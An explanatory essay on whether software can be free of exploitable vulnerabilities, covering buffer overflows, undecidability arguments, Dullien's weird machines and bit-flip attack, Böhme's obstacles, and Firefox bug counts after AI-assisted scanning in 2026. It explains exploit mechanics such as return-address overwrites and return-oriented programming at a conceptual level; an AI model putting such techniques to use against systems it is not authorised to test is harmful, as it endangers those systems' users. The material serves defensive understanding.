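# Whether software can be free of exploitable vulnerabilities, and what that means for the security of advanced AI

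## What is an exploitable vulnerability?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker violate a rule the computer system should enforce, such as who may read a file or run a command. Researchers have found so many of these flaws, in so many kinds of software, that people often say all code contains them and that a capable enough attacker can therefore always get in. This claim matters for advanced AI because companies rely on ordinary software to protect AI models from theft and to limit what the models can do, and because AI models now find and exploit such flaws themselves. People can mean several things by the claim, and whether it is true depends on which one they mean.

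Definitions of "vulnerability" vary. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, defines the word in terms of a security policy, the rules about who may do what. The policy may be "explicit or implicit", since most software has no written policy. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions. Several refer to a security policy, but one covers any error in software that permits unintended behaviour. By that definition every bug is a vulnerability, and "all code has vulnerabilities" means little more than "all code has mistakes". The stricter sense, a flaw that somebody can use to break a rule, is the one that matters for security.

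### A message and sixteen bytes

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for an incoming message (one byte holds one character of plain English text). The sender transmits the message together with a number declaring its length, and the program copies that many bytes. In the programming language C:

```c
void receive(const char *message, size_t declared) {
    char space[16];
    memcpy(space, message, declared);
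    /* ... use the message ... */
}
```

A sender who declares 5 and sends "hello" causes no trouble, but one who declares 40 makes the program write 24 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there.

The bug is the missing comparison between the declared length and 16. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on who controls the declared length. An attacker can use the mistake if the length comes from strangers on a network, but not if only the program's own routines call this one, always with ten-byte messages. A bug can become a vulnerability years after it is written. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that was introduced in 2003 but became exposed only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010.

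An exploit is an input, or a sequence of actions, that uses the vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. In this example, it would be a particular string of 40 bytes. Close to the 16-byte space, the program usually stores a return address, which is where the processor continues when the routine ends. The attacker arranges the surplus bytes to replace this address with one of their choosing, and the processor continues there instead. Meaningless bytes in the same position would only crash the program. MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for this mistake in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists both outcomes. It also lists defences in modern systems, such as randomising the memory layout so that the attacker cannot predict addresses, and rates them as incomplete protection.

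One line before the copy removes the flaw:

```c
    if (declared > sizeof space) return;
```

After this line, the declared length is a whole number from 0 to 16 (the type `size_t` has no negative values). The copy fills positions 0 to 15 at most, and position 15 is the last one in the space. This holds for every message and every declared length, so even a highly skilled attacker cannot make the copy overflow.

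It covers only overflows, though. A sender could declare a length of 16 bytes but transmit only 3. The program would then also copy the 13 bytes after the message in memory, and if it later sent the message back, the sender might receive part of someone else's data. Preventing that requires another check, which compares the declared length with the number of bytes that actually arrived.

This example is close to a real case. In March 2026 FreeBSD (2026), an operating system project, issued a security advisory about a routine that copied part of a network packet into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. The advisory credits Nicholas Carlini, using Anthropic's AI model Claude, with the discovery. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), the space held 128 bytes and the routine used 32 of them for its own purposes, which left 96 for the copied data, but earlier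 code let through as many as 400. An attacker could therefore write up to 304 bytes of their choice past the end. In *rpcsec_gss*, the developer markj (2026) describes the fix, which checks at run time that the copy fits.

### Secure against whom, and for what

A program is flawed only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. For the routine above, the specification could include a rule that it write only inside the 16 bytes, whatever the message and the declared length. Without a specification, even simple arithmetic can be hard to judge. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives two almost identical programs for the factorial of 30 (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 30), one in the language OCaml and one in Haskell. The Haskell program prints a 33-digit number and the OCaml program an 18-digit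 one, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around when they overflow. The OCaml program is wrong if the specification requires the mathematical factorial, but right if it requires the result in OCaml's own arithmetic.

Security also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, do and spend, and of what the defender is protecting. A much-read answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange shows why, using a function that compares a guess to a secret character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The function always returns the right answer, but it runs slightly longer when more of the opening characters match, so an attacker who can time it precisely can work out the secret one character at a time. For a secret of eight lower-case letters, blind guessing could take 26⁸ attempts, about 209 billion. With timing, 26 × 8 = 208 guesses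 are enough, apart from repetitions to average out noise. Programmers call a leak through timing, power use or another physical effect a side channel. The function protects the secret from an attacker who sees only its answers, but not from one who can also time it. A claim that software is secure therefore has to specify both the attacker and the property being protected.

The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can supply input or otherwise act on a system. FreeBSD's flaw was in an optional module, and according to the advisory, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that does not load the module is not vulnerable, even if the faulty code is on the disk. The flaw was 17 years old, according to Help Net Security, and it was a zero-day until the project published its fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which defenders have no fix yet, usually because they do not know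 about it.

Memory safety is the property that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. C leaves this to the programmer. Java and some other languages check every array access and stop any that would go out of bounds, so in Java the uncorrected routine would fail with an error instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, states that memory-safe languages can prevent this entire family of flaws. It warns that programmers can switch the protection off, and that using a safe language in one part of a product does not fix unsafe libraries in another. The comparison function would still leak in Java, because memory safety does not address that flaw.

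Fuzzing tests a program with many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. A fuzzer would break the 16-byte routine almost immediately, since most random lengths exceed 16. But a fuzzer only samples the possible inputs, so it may never find a flaw that needs a rare combination to trigger it. Every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the FFmpeg flaw for 16 years. Bernardi and colleagues cite a similar case at Amazon, where extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing missed a bug in the DynamoDB database.

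### Four readings of "all code contains exploits"

The Stack Exchange answer about timing belongs to a discussion that began in 2019, when someone asked why companies could not update their software until no vulnerabilities remained. Another reply begins with "Yes", on the ground that programmers can prove code correct. It then brings in faulty processors, radiation, and a junior operator who shows a colleague a confidential record, and ends with "no". Along the way the subject has changed from a program to an entire organisation. The security writer Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), calls vulnerability-free code "an impossible goal" and, in the next sentence, allows that code could become "essentially vulnerability-free" if AI tools got good enough. Both remarks are defensible, because the slogan has at least four readings:

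- (a) Every possible program has an exploitable vulnerability.
- (b) Every large program in use has one.
- (c) Every deployed system has one, counting its hardware, settings and people.
- (d) A capable enough attacker always finds one.

A single counterexample refutes (a). The corrected routine is one for the property of never writing outside its space. A commenter on Stack Exchange offers a simpler example, a toy whose chip only blinks a light and takes no input that a remote attacker could use. Defending (a) would require a theorem. Undecidability, which people sometimes propose, is not enough, because it means only that no single method can settle certain questions for every program. It leaves open whether a particular program is sound.

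If (a) were true, (b) would follow, since large programs are among the possible ones. But (b) could be true even though (a) is false, because short programs may be free of exploitable vulnerabilities while every large one has some. The evidence for (b) comes from real software, especially old code that many people have examined. Anthropic reported in 2026 that many of the vulnerabilities its model Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such finds make (b) more plausible but don't prove it for every large program. Searching a large program and finding nothing wouldn't refute (b) either, because the search could have missed something. Proving one large program secure would refute (b), but only for the property that the proof covers.

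Claim (c) could be true even if all code were perfect. CERT/CC counts configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment among the causes of vulnerabilities, and an attacker can also trick an employee into giving them access. Conversely, (b) could be true and (c) false, because some devices run only a small program, and others run a large, flawed one that no outsider's input can reach. Investigations of how intruders got in, and trials against hardware and staff as well as code, bear on (c) because they cover whole systems.

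Claim (d) combines two ideas, that a vulnerability exists and that the attacker's search finds it. A vulnerability can exist for a long time without being found, as the OpenBSD bug did for 27 years before Anthropic's model found it. If the vulnerability doesn't exist, ability doesn't help, and even an attacker of unlimited ability would find no overflow in the corrected routine. Claim (d) therefore adds a claim about searching, and the relevant evidence is how much a search costs, how that cost falls as attackers improve, and whether defenders find the same flaws first. Help Net Security reports that the search that found the OpenBSD bug took roughly 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000.

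The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson makes a well-known argument for (d) in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a hundred. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which understates the attacker's advantage on his own assumptions.) As he acknowledges, the conclusion depends heavily on the number of bugs. With twenty such bugs instead of a million, the same attacker would need about 50,000 years to find one, and the defender would need about five. Anderson says the number could be reduced by a single fix that removes a whole class of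 bugs, such as a better compiler, or by making the security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs.

### Why so much software is flawed

The record behind (b) shows what software companies have produced, which depends on what they had reason to pay for. Anderson mainly argues that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from technical difficulty. Many software products become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them, and users who have invested in one find it costly to leave. A company that arrives early can therefore take most of the market. Under those conditions, Anderson considers it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also makes a platform harder to write applications for, which drives away the outside developers it needs.

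Buyers could press vendors for better security if they could recognise secure products, but mostly they cannot. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. A vendor who spends more on security is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because customers cannot see the extra security they would be paying for.

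Being able to patch software later gives vendors more reason to release it early. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model a vendor that can repair every copy of a program for little more than the cost of repairing one. The vendor gains by releasing a buggier product sooner and fixing it once the market has grown. Even so, a monopolist in their model releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Having software earlier is thus worth some bugs at release, at least where the people who benefit are also the ones the bugs harm.

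The people who could protect a system often don't suffer the harm when its security fails. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers being used against Amazon. He also compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security yet suffered much less fraud, and Anderson's explanation is that they had a reason to spend the money well.

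People who buy and oversee software still describe the market this way. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), head of information security at the bank JPMorganChase, says fierce competition has led suppliers to put rapid feature development ahead of robust security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks enough commercial reason to do so, and that customers, insurers, government and wider society bear the cost (quoted in The Record, *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*, 2025).

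The most popular Stack Exchange answer ranks complexity above all of this, because modern programs rest on so many layers of older code that nobody understands the whole. Complexity surely explains many subtle flaws, but it explains a missing length check less well. CISA says people have known how to prevent such overflows for twenty years, and calls them "unforgivable defects". According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, MIT fixed its own copy of the FreeBSD code in 2007, a year before FreeBSD imported the unfixed version. A race for market share is a poor explanation in this case, since FreeBSD gives its system away. More likely, nobody was responsible for comparing the two copies.

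Governments have begun to change the incentives by law. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Heavier duties follow on 11 December 2027. According to a developer quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they include at least five years of free security updates, which would make it more expensive to sell products first and fix them later.

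## Does any theorem say that all software is exploitable?

The length-checked routine is a counterexample to reading (a), that every possible program has an exploitable vulnerability. People still defend this reading by citing theorems about the limits of computation. GrammaTech, which makes bug-finding software, recounts that when its chief executive described the product to a job applicant's reference, the reference replied, "By the halting problem, everybody knows that is completely impossible!" Roger Schell, who in 1972 proposed building operating systems around a small secure kernel, makes a similar argument in *Cyber Defense Triad For Where Security Matters*. He writes that securing a system by finding and patching its holes is "effectively non-computable", and that "uncountable flaws remain" after programmers have fixed the known ones.

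### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Ron Pressler's essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose that a program H could do it, so that H(M, x) is true if program M stops on input x, and false if M runs forever. Anyone could then write a program G:

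```
G(y):  if H(y, y) is false, stop
       otherwise, loop forever
```

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

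"Never prints the password" is a property of this kind. If a checker could always decide it, we could use the checker to find out whether a program M stops on an input x. We would write a new program that runs M on x, with M's output switched off, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for memory errors if the last step writes past the end of an array instead.

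### From "no general method" to "no secure program"

Reading (a) doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which rules out only a single checker that is right about all programs. The theorem applies to a property only if some programs have it, so applying it to security requires that some programs are secure, which contradicts reading (a). If reading (a) were true, a checker could answer "insecure" every time and never be wrong.

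Mathematicians can also settle whether particular programs halt, even though no general method for the halting problem exists. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) does this for every Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that has five internal states and starts on a blank tape. The project listed 181,385,789 of these machines, enough to represent all the others, and determined whether each one ever halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checked every step of the proof.

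Programmers also have the advantage of choosing which programs to write. A compiler can reject every program it can't confirm is safe, though it will then reject some safe ones too. Or the language can require a check on every array access, as Java does. No Java program that keeps to the language's rules can write outside an array. Because all such programs share this property, it is trivial in Rice's sense, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

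The same choice exists for rules about who may access what. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide, for every system of access rules, whether somebody could ever obtain a right they should not have, as *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) recalls. The proof uses a deliberately artificial set of rules that simulates a Turing machine. For a simpler scheme, in which users can only take, grant, create and remove rights, an algorithm can decide this in time proportional to the size of the system.

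Some individual programs do have properties that nobody can prove. Pressler describes one that derives theorems from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms. Stefan O'Rear built a version with 1,919 states, comparable to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Assuming the axioms are consistent, a version with an added last line that prints the password would never leak it, but nobody could prove from the axioms that it never leaks. This does not support reading (a) either. An exploit is a finite series of steps that anyone can replay, and the replay proves that the program is insecure. If nobody can prove a program either secure or insecure, it therefore has no exploit, at least for rules that a finite run can visibly break.

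Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state a program can reach, but there can be too many states to check in practice. Even 16 bytes can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Pressler gives a ten-line program that, with large enough integers, crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for about 270 years when he wrote. He concludes that no generally useful language makes every program feasible to verify, but that nothing prevents people from verifying "some programs some of the time for some properties".

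*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues more carefully from undecidability to real insecurity. It treats the inputs a program should accept as a language. If the language is complicated enough, no algorithm can decide whether an input belongs to it, so the program's checks will probably differ from what the programmer intended, and attackers can exploit the difference. SQL, the language for querying databases, became this complicated when it gained recursive queries. The paper concludes that a system whose valid inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure".

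That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. A program can reject any input it fails to validate within a fixed number of steps, so that it never accepts unchecked input, though it will reject some valid input. Their own remedy is similar. Each application defines a small, simple subset of SQL and rejects everything else, which they say completely prevents SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Schell likewise argues against relying on finding and patching holes. He wants small kernels that people can verify, and reports that at least six operating systems built on such kernels ran for years without a reported security patch.

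### Programming a broken program

Undecidability does not determine how much an attacker can do once a program has gone wrong. Thomas Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives a precise account of this. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with certain states and a rule for how each input moves it from one state to another. The program imitates that machine on a real computer, which has many more possible states. Some match intended states, and others occur briefly during an intended step. Dullien calls the rest weird states. A programming mistake, faulty hardware, or an error in copying the program can put the computer into a weird state.

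In a weird state, the code keeps running, but on data the programmer never expected. Each further input triggers another of these operations, so the attacker's inputs act as instructions for an unintended computer, the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules. The attacker prepares a suitable starting state, gets the computer into a weird state, and then sends the inputs that make up the program. A vulnerability is exploitable if the attacker can use this process to reach a state that breaks a rule.

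*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), which builds on this work, gives return-oriented programming as one of the starkest examples. The attacker overwrites memory with a series of return addresses, each pointing to a fragment of the program's own code. The processor runs the fragments in order, and together they do what the attacker wants using only instructions that were already in the program.

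Many researchers measure a weird machine by whether it could perform any computation, given enough memory. Collins and colleagues argue that the software behind encrypted web connections inevitably has this power, because it needs storage, arithmetic, conditions and loops. But a machine can compute a great deal without breaking a security rule, which is why Dullien defines exploits by the rule they break. Collins and colleagues do break such a rule, using a client that bypasses a check on encryption strength by renegotiating the connection halfway through. They ran this attack against a deliberately vulnerable server they had built with code from the OpenSSL library. According to them, Google's BoringSSL removes that kind of renegotiation, so a designer can remove the feature the attack needs.

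### One flipped bit

Dullien tests his definitions on a tiny program that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Each password and each secret is a nonzero 32-bit number. When anyone sends a stored password, the program returns the matching secret and deletes the pair.

The security rule is a game in which the attacker sends some inputs, the defender stores a random password and secret, and the attacker sends more inputs. If the attacker sends *n* inputs in total, the chance of obtaining the secret should be at most *n*/2³², which is what guessing would achieve. Dullien also lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment after the defender's turn, and flip any single bit of memory outside the seven cells that represent the processor's registers. Few real attackers have such precise control, but a program that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

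He writes two versions of the program, and the faster one uses linked lists. Each entry occupies three memory cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry, and the program searches by following the addresses. The attacker stores and deletes a few password-secret pairs so that one of their own entries lands in cells 6 to 8, directly before the defender's entry in cells 9 to 11. Another of the attacker's entries holds the address 6. The attacker flips the last bit of that address, changing it from 6 (110 in binary) to 7 (111), so the program now treats cells 7 to 9 as an entry.

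| Memory cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | attacker's password | attacker's secret | next address | defender's password | defender's secret | next address |
| Meaning after the flip | | password | secret | next address | | |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7, which they know because they chose it. The program finds a match, prints the content of cell 8 and deletes the supposed entry. To delete an entry, the program writes the address of the next free space, here 12, into the entry's third cell. In this case the third cell is cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret. The attack takes nine inputs, and nine blind guesses would succeed about once in 477 million attempts. The processor follows the program's normal instructions throughout, so a defence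 that only checks for hijacked return addresses would not detect the attack.

The slower version keeps the pairs in one long array and searches it from beginning to end. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien shows that an attacker without the extra power could achieve the same thing in every case:

- If the attacker knows the password of the altered pair, they could have retrieved the secret and stored the altered pair themselves.
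- If they don't know the password, flipping one of its bits produces another password that they don't know.
- If the flip makes two passwords equal, the one that changed was a single bit away from the other. An attacker who knew the other could have sent the first one directly.

To get an altered pair into the right position, an attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier places with dummy pairs and then empty them again. The bit flip therefore helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra inputs would. Those inputs raise the chance of guessing the secret by about 1 in 430,000, whichever bit the attacker flips.

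The result assumes that the program is correct when nobody tampers with memory, and it covers only the game as Dullien defines it. In his published code, retrieving a secret from the array erases the password but leaves the secret in its cell. If the defender had already retrieved their secret, the attacker could flip one bit of the erased password to change it from 0 to 1, send 1 as the password, and receive the old secret. The theorem holds because the defender in the game never retrieves anything, but a real user would retrieve their secrets. Erasing the secret as well would stop this attack.

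Dullien thinks unexploitable programs like the array version are the exception when attackers have enough time. Even a linked list gave the attacker in his example everything needed, and more complicated programs provide more operations to use. Experts have often misjudged particular bugs, including one in the Apache web server that many thought harmless until somebody exploited it. He calls proving non-exploitability "supremely difficult" for complex systems, but he has shown that it is possible for a small one.

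### Böhme's case for assuming flaws

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Marcel Böhme, 2024) argues that we must "assume that exploitable security flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system". It lists nine obstacles to reliable statements about security and illustrates them with real failures, many of which happened despite credible assurances. Some obstacles are limits of logic, and others are practical difficulties that effort or money can reduce.

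Developers may not know every property that a system needs. In 2018 Google released an Android tool for cropping images, and in 2023 researchers found that the files still contained the parts users had cropped out, which could include a credit card number. The leftover secret in Dullien's array is a similar oversight. No proof can show that a list of required properties is complete, because the list depends on what people want to protect and on harms they may not have imagined. This limit is logical and permanent, but a particular list may still be complete, even though no one can be certain that it is.

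Even a known property needs a definition that a tool can check. Someone might define "attackers must not run their own code" as a list of forbidden system calls and leave one out. This difficulty is mostly practical, since people can improve a definition. It hardly arises for properties that are already exact, such as "writes only inside these 16 bytes".

Three more obstacles concern the difference between the system people analyse and the one that runs. First, proofs rest on assumptions. Böhme cites Bognar and colleagues, who examined two hardware designs with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions and showed how to exploit every one. Second, an analysis can miss flaws at a lower level of detail than it covers. SHA-3 is a highly regarded method for computing digital fingerprints of data, but a buffer overflow in its most widely used implementation allowed attackers to run their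 own code. Third, people have to trust their tools. Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a vulnerability into the programs it translates and the same behaviour into every new copy of itself, so that the behaviour doesn't appear in its published source code.

These obstacles are partly logical, because every proof starts from premises it does not prove, and no proof can guarantee that a physical chip behaves as described. How much this matters in a given case is a practical question, because engineers can test the premises and extend a proof from the design to the code and then to the compiled program. Böhme quotes Herley and van Oorschot, who see "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks. That is true of physical systems, so it applies more to reading (c), which is about whole deployed systems, than to (a) or (b).

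Another obstacle is that testing only samples a program's possible runs. A person reading the code of Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, found a one-line division by zero that years of fuzzing had missed. Proofs that cover every input do not have this weakness. Böhme also lists the theorems of Gödel and Rice, which are purely logical limits, but adds that in practice they "have never stopped us from making progress". His shorter article, *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025), gives just two reasons why nobody can guarantee security, the unknown properties and the gap between model and machine, and does not include Rice's theorem.

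His last two obstacles are economic. One is that other goals, such as speed, compete with security. Microsoft's browser team found that switching off one speed optimisation could block half of the Chrome exploits used by attackers. The other is that a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Both obstacles are practical, and incentives can change. According to Böhme, Apple's defences have made iPhones far harder to break into, although researchers kept succeeding for years.

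Böhme's nine obstacles justify assuming that flaws exist and continuing to look for them, but they don't show that every large system has a flaw. He compares security tools to a fishing net and claims that some fish will slip through any net. His reasons establish only that nobody can be certain the net caught everything. He also doesn't say how large "sufficiently large" is, so no single secure program could prove him wrong. His 2025 article treats security as a matter of degree, measured by what an attack would cost. He reasons that if a company offers a reward for reports of flaws and receives none, breaking its system probably costs at least as much as the reward.

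### What theory leaves open

Reading (a) is false for any property that somebody has proved of even one program, as with the 16-byte routine and Dullien's array version. If "secure" means "secure in every respect that anyone might ever care about", nobody can prove (a) false this way, because nobody can write that property down. But no theorem proves (a) in that sense either.

No theorem establishes (b), that every large program in use has an exploitable vulnerability, either. The usual argument for (b) is statistical. Suppose that each thousand lines of code has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the rest. A program of a million lines then has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of containing none. If the chance per thousand lines were 1 in 100,000, the same program would have a 99% chance of containing none. The actual rate depends on how people write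 and check the code, which mathematics doesn't determine. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, checked its code with a formal proof, while most software has had only testing and review.

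## Are the flaws in widely used software running out?

Mathematics does not settle whether reading (b) is true, that every large program in use has an exploitable vulnerability, so the evidence has to come from the software itself. Nobody can directly count all the flaws in a large program, but researchers can count the ones people find and check whether finds become rarer over the years. If finds do become rarer, a program that people keep repairing might eventually have no flaws left, and (b) would then be false for that program.

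### Two early studies

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and patching flaws was improving software. He took dated reports from a public vulnerability database, grouped them by program and by the year each flaw first appeared in a release, and checked whether discoveries in each group slowed down. He could not rule out that the rate was constant. A constant rate would mean that the supply of flaws is so large that years of patching barely reduce it. In that case, Rescorla argued, publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because each announcement helps attackers against everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

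His database was a poor guide to when programmers had introduced each flaw. In *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) used OpenBSD's source code history to date each flaw. They covered 15 releases over seven and a half years, starting in 1998. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the first of these releases, and people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of them. But Ozment and Schechter estimated that reports of these original flaws slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42. Using a statistical model, they also estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the period.

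That estimate covers only the kinds of flaw people were finding with the tools of the time. The 27-year-old bug that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 was in the code for most of the study period, and nobody reported it. When discoveries slow down, there may be few flaws left, or searchers may have found most of what their methods can reach. Trying a new method helps to show which is true, because it should find many more flaws only if the old methods were the limit.

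### Firefox in the spring of 2026

Mozilla's web browser Firefox is a good test because it is more than twenty years old, and Mozilla's staff, outside researchers and fuzzers have examined it for most of that time. Mozilla still fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025.

In early 2026 Firefox's security team used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, the scan produced 112 distinct reports, and 22 of them proved to be security bugs. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in all of 2025. It released the fixes in Firefox 148. The team then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs the model had found.

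Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One was 20 years old and another 15. Some were simple once somebody knew where to look. For example, a cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and a special setting makes it span all the remaining ones. Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535. A page that used the special setting and added more rows than that bypassed the usual limit and made the number overflow. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

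Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111 in roughly equal parts with Mythos Preview, other AI models, and older techniques such as fuzzing. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026) puts the total for the previous 14 months at about 420. The earlier steady rate of 20 to 30 fixes a month therefore reflected the limits of the search, and a better method could find far more flaws.

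These are counts of bugs, some of which may not be exploitable. Mozilla gives a high rating to any flaw that ordinary browsing could trigger and that shows a dangerous symptom, such as a write outside the permitted memory. It assumes that an attacker could exploit such a flaw with enough effort, and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. A single flaw is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. Attackers normally need one flaw to get control inside the sandbox and another to get out.

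Earlier defensive work also stopped some of the model's attempts. Researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing these templates in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each escape separately. In the logs, Mozilla found that the model had tried this route many times and always failed.

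### The argument that defects are finite

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Attackers have had the advantage, he says, because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert work finding one that automated tools miss. If machines can find everything that experts can, such flaws will take little effort to find, and defenders can remove them first. Holley says his team had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not, and that an elite researcher could have found every flaw the model found. He doubts that later models will uncover entirely new kinds, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it.

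Having a finite number of bugs proves little by itself, since the million bugs in Ross Anderson's imaginary product are also finite. The conclusion also requires that the search reach every flaw and that programmers add new flaws more slowly than the search removes them. On the first point, Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and that it was mostly scanning parts of the code that people or automated signals had selected. On the second, Holley adds in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs could then become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

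Firefox's later releases are a better test. The one at the end of September fixed 76 flaws (Antipov, 2026, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*). Firefox 158, released on 13 October, fixed 77 (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The two October releases fixed 244 flaws in total, well below April's 423 but still about ten times the monthly rate of 2025.

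Comparing single releases can mislead. Mozilla now releases Firefox every two weeks, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026), so each release contains fixes from a shorter period. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many of the memory errors its own staff found under one public identifier, but now publishes a separate notice for each. The newsletter gives no date for this change, so it may account for part of the jump from 77 to 167. Because grouping can only make a count too low, 244 is a minimum for October.

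The severity of the flaws has hardly changed. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that 108 of the 167 flaws were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low. High-severity flaws made up 65% of the total, compared with 66% of the 271 in April. There is no sign yet that searchers are running out of serious flaws and finding mostly minor ones.

Six months after Holley's post, defenders were still finding many serious flaws in Firefox. This doesn't refute him, because the number of finds can stay high while the number of remaining flaws falls. His team kept searching with newer models, which may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Some of October's flaws may also have been in code written after April. Unlike Ozment and Schechter's analysis of OpenBSD, the Firefox totals don't separate old flaws from new ones.

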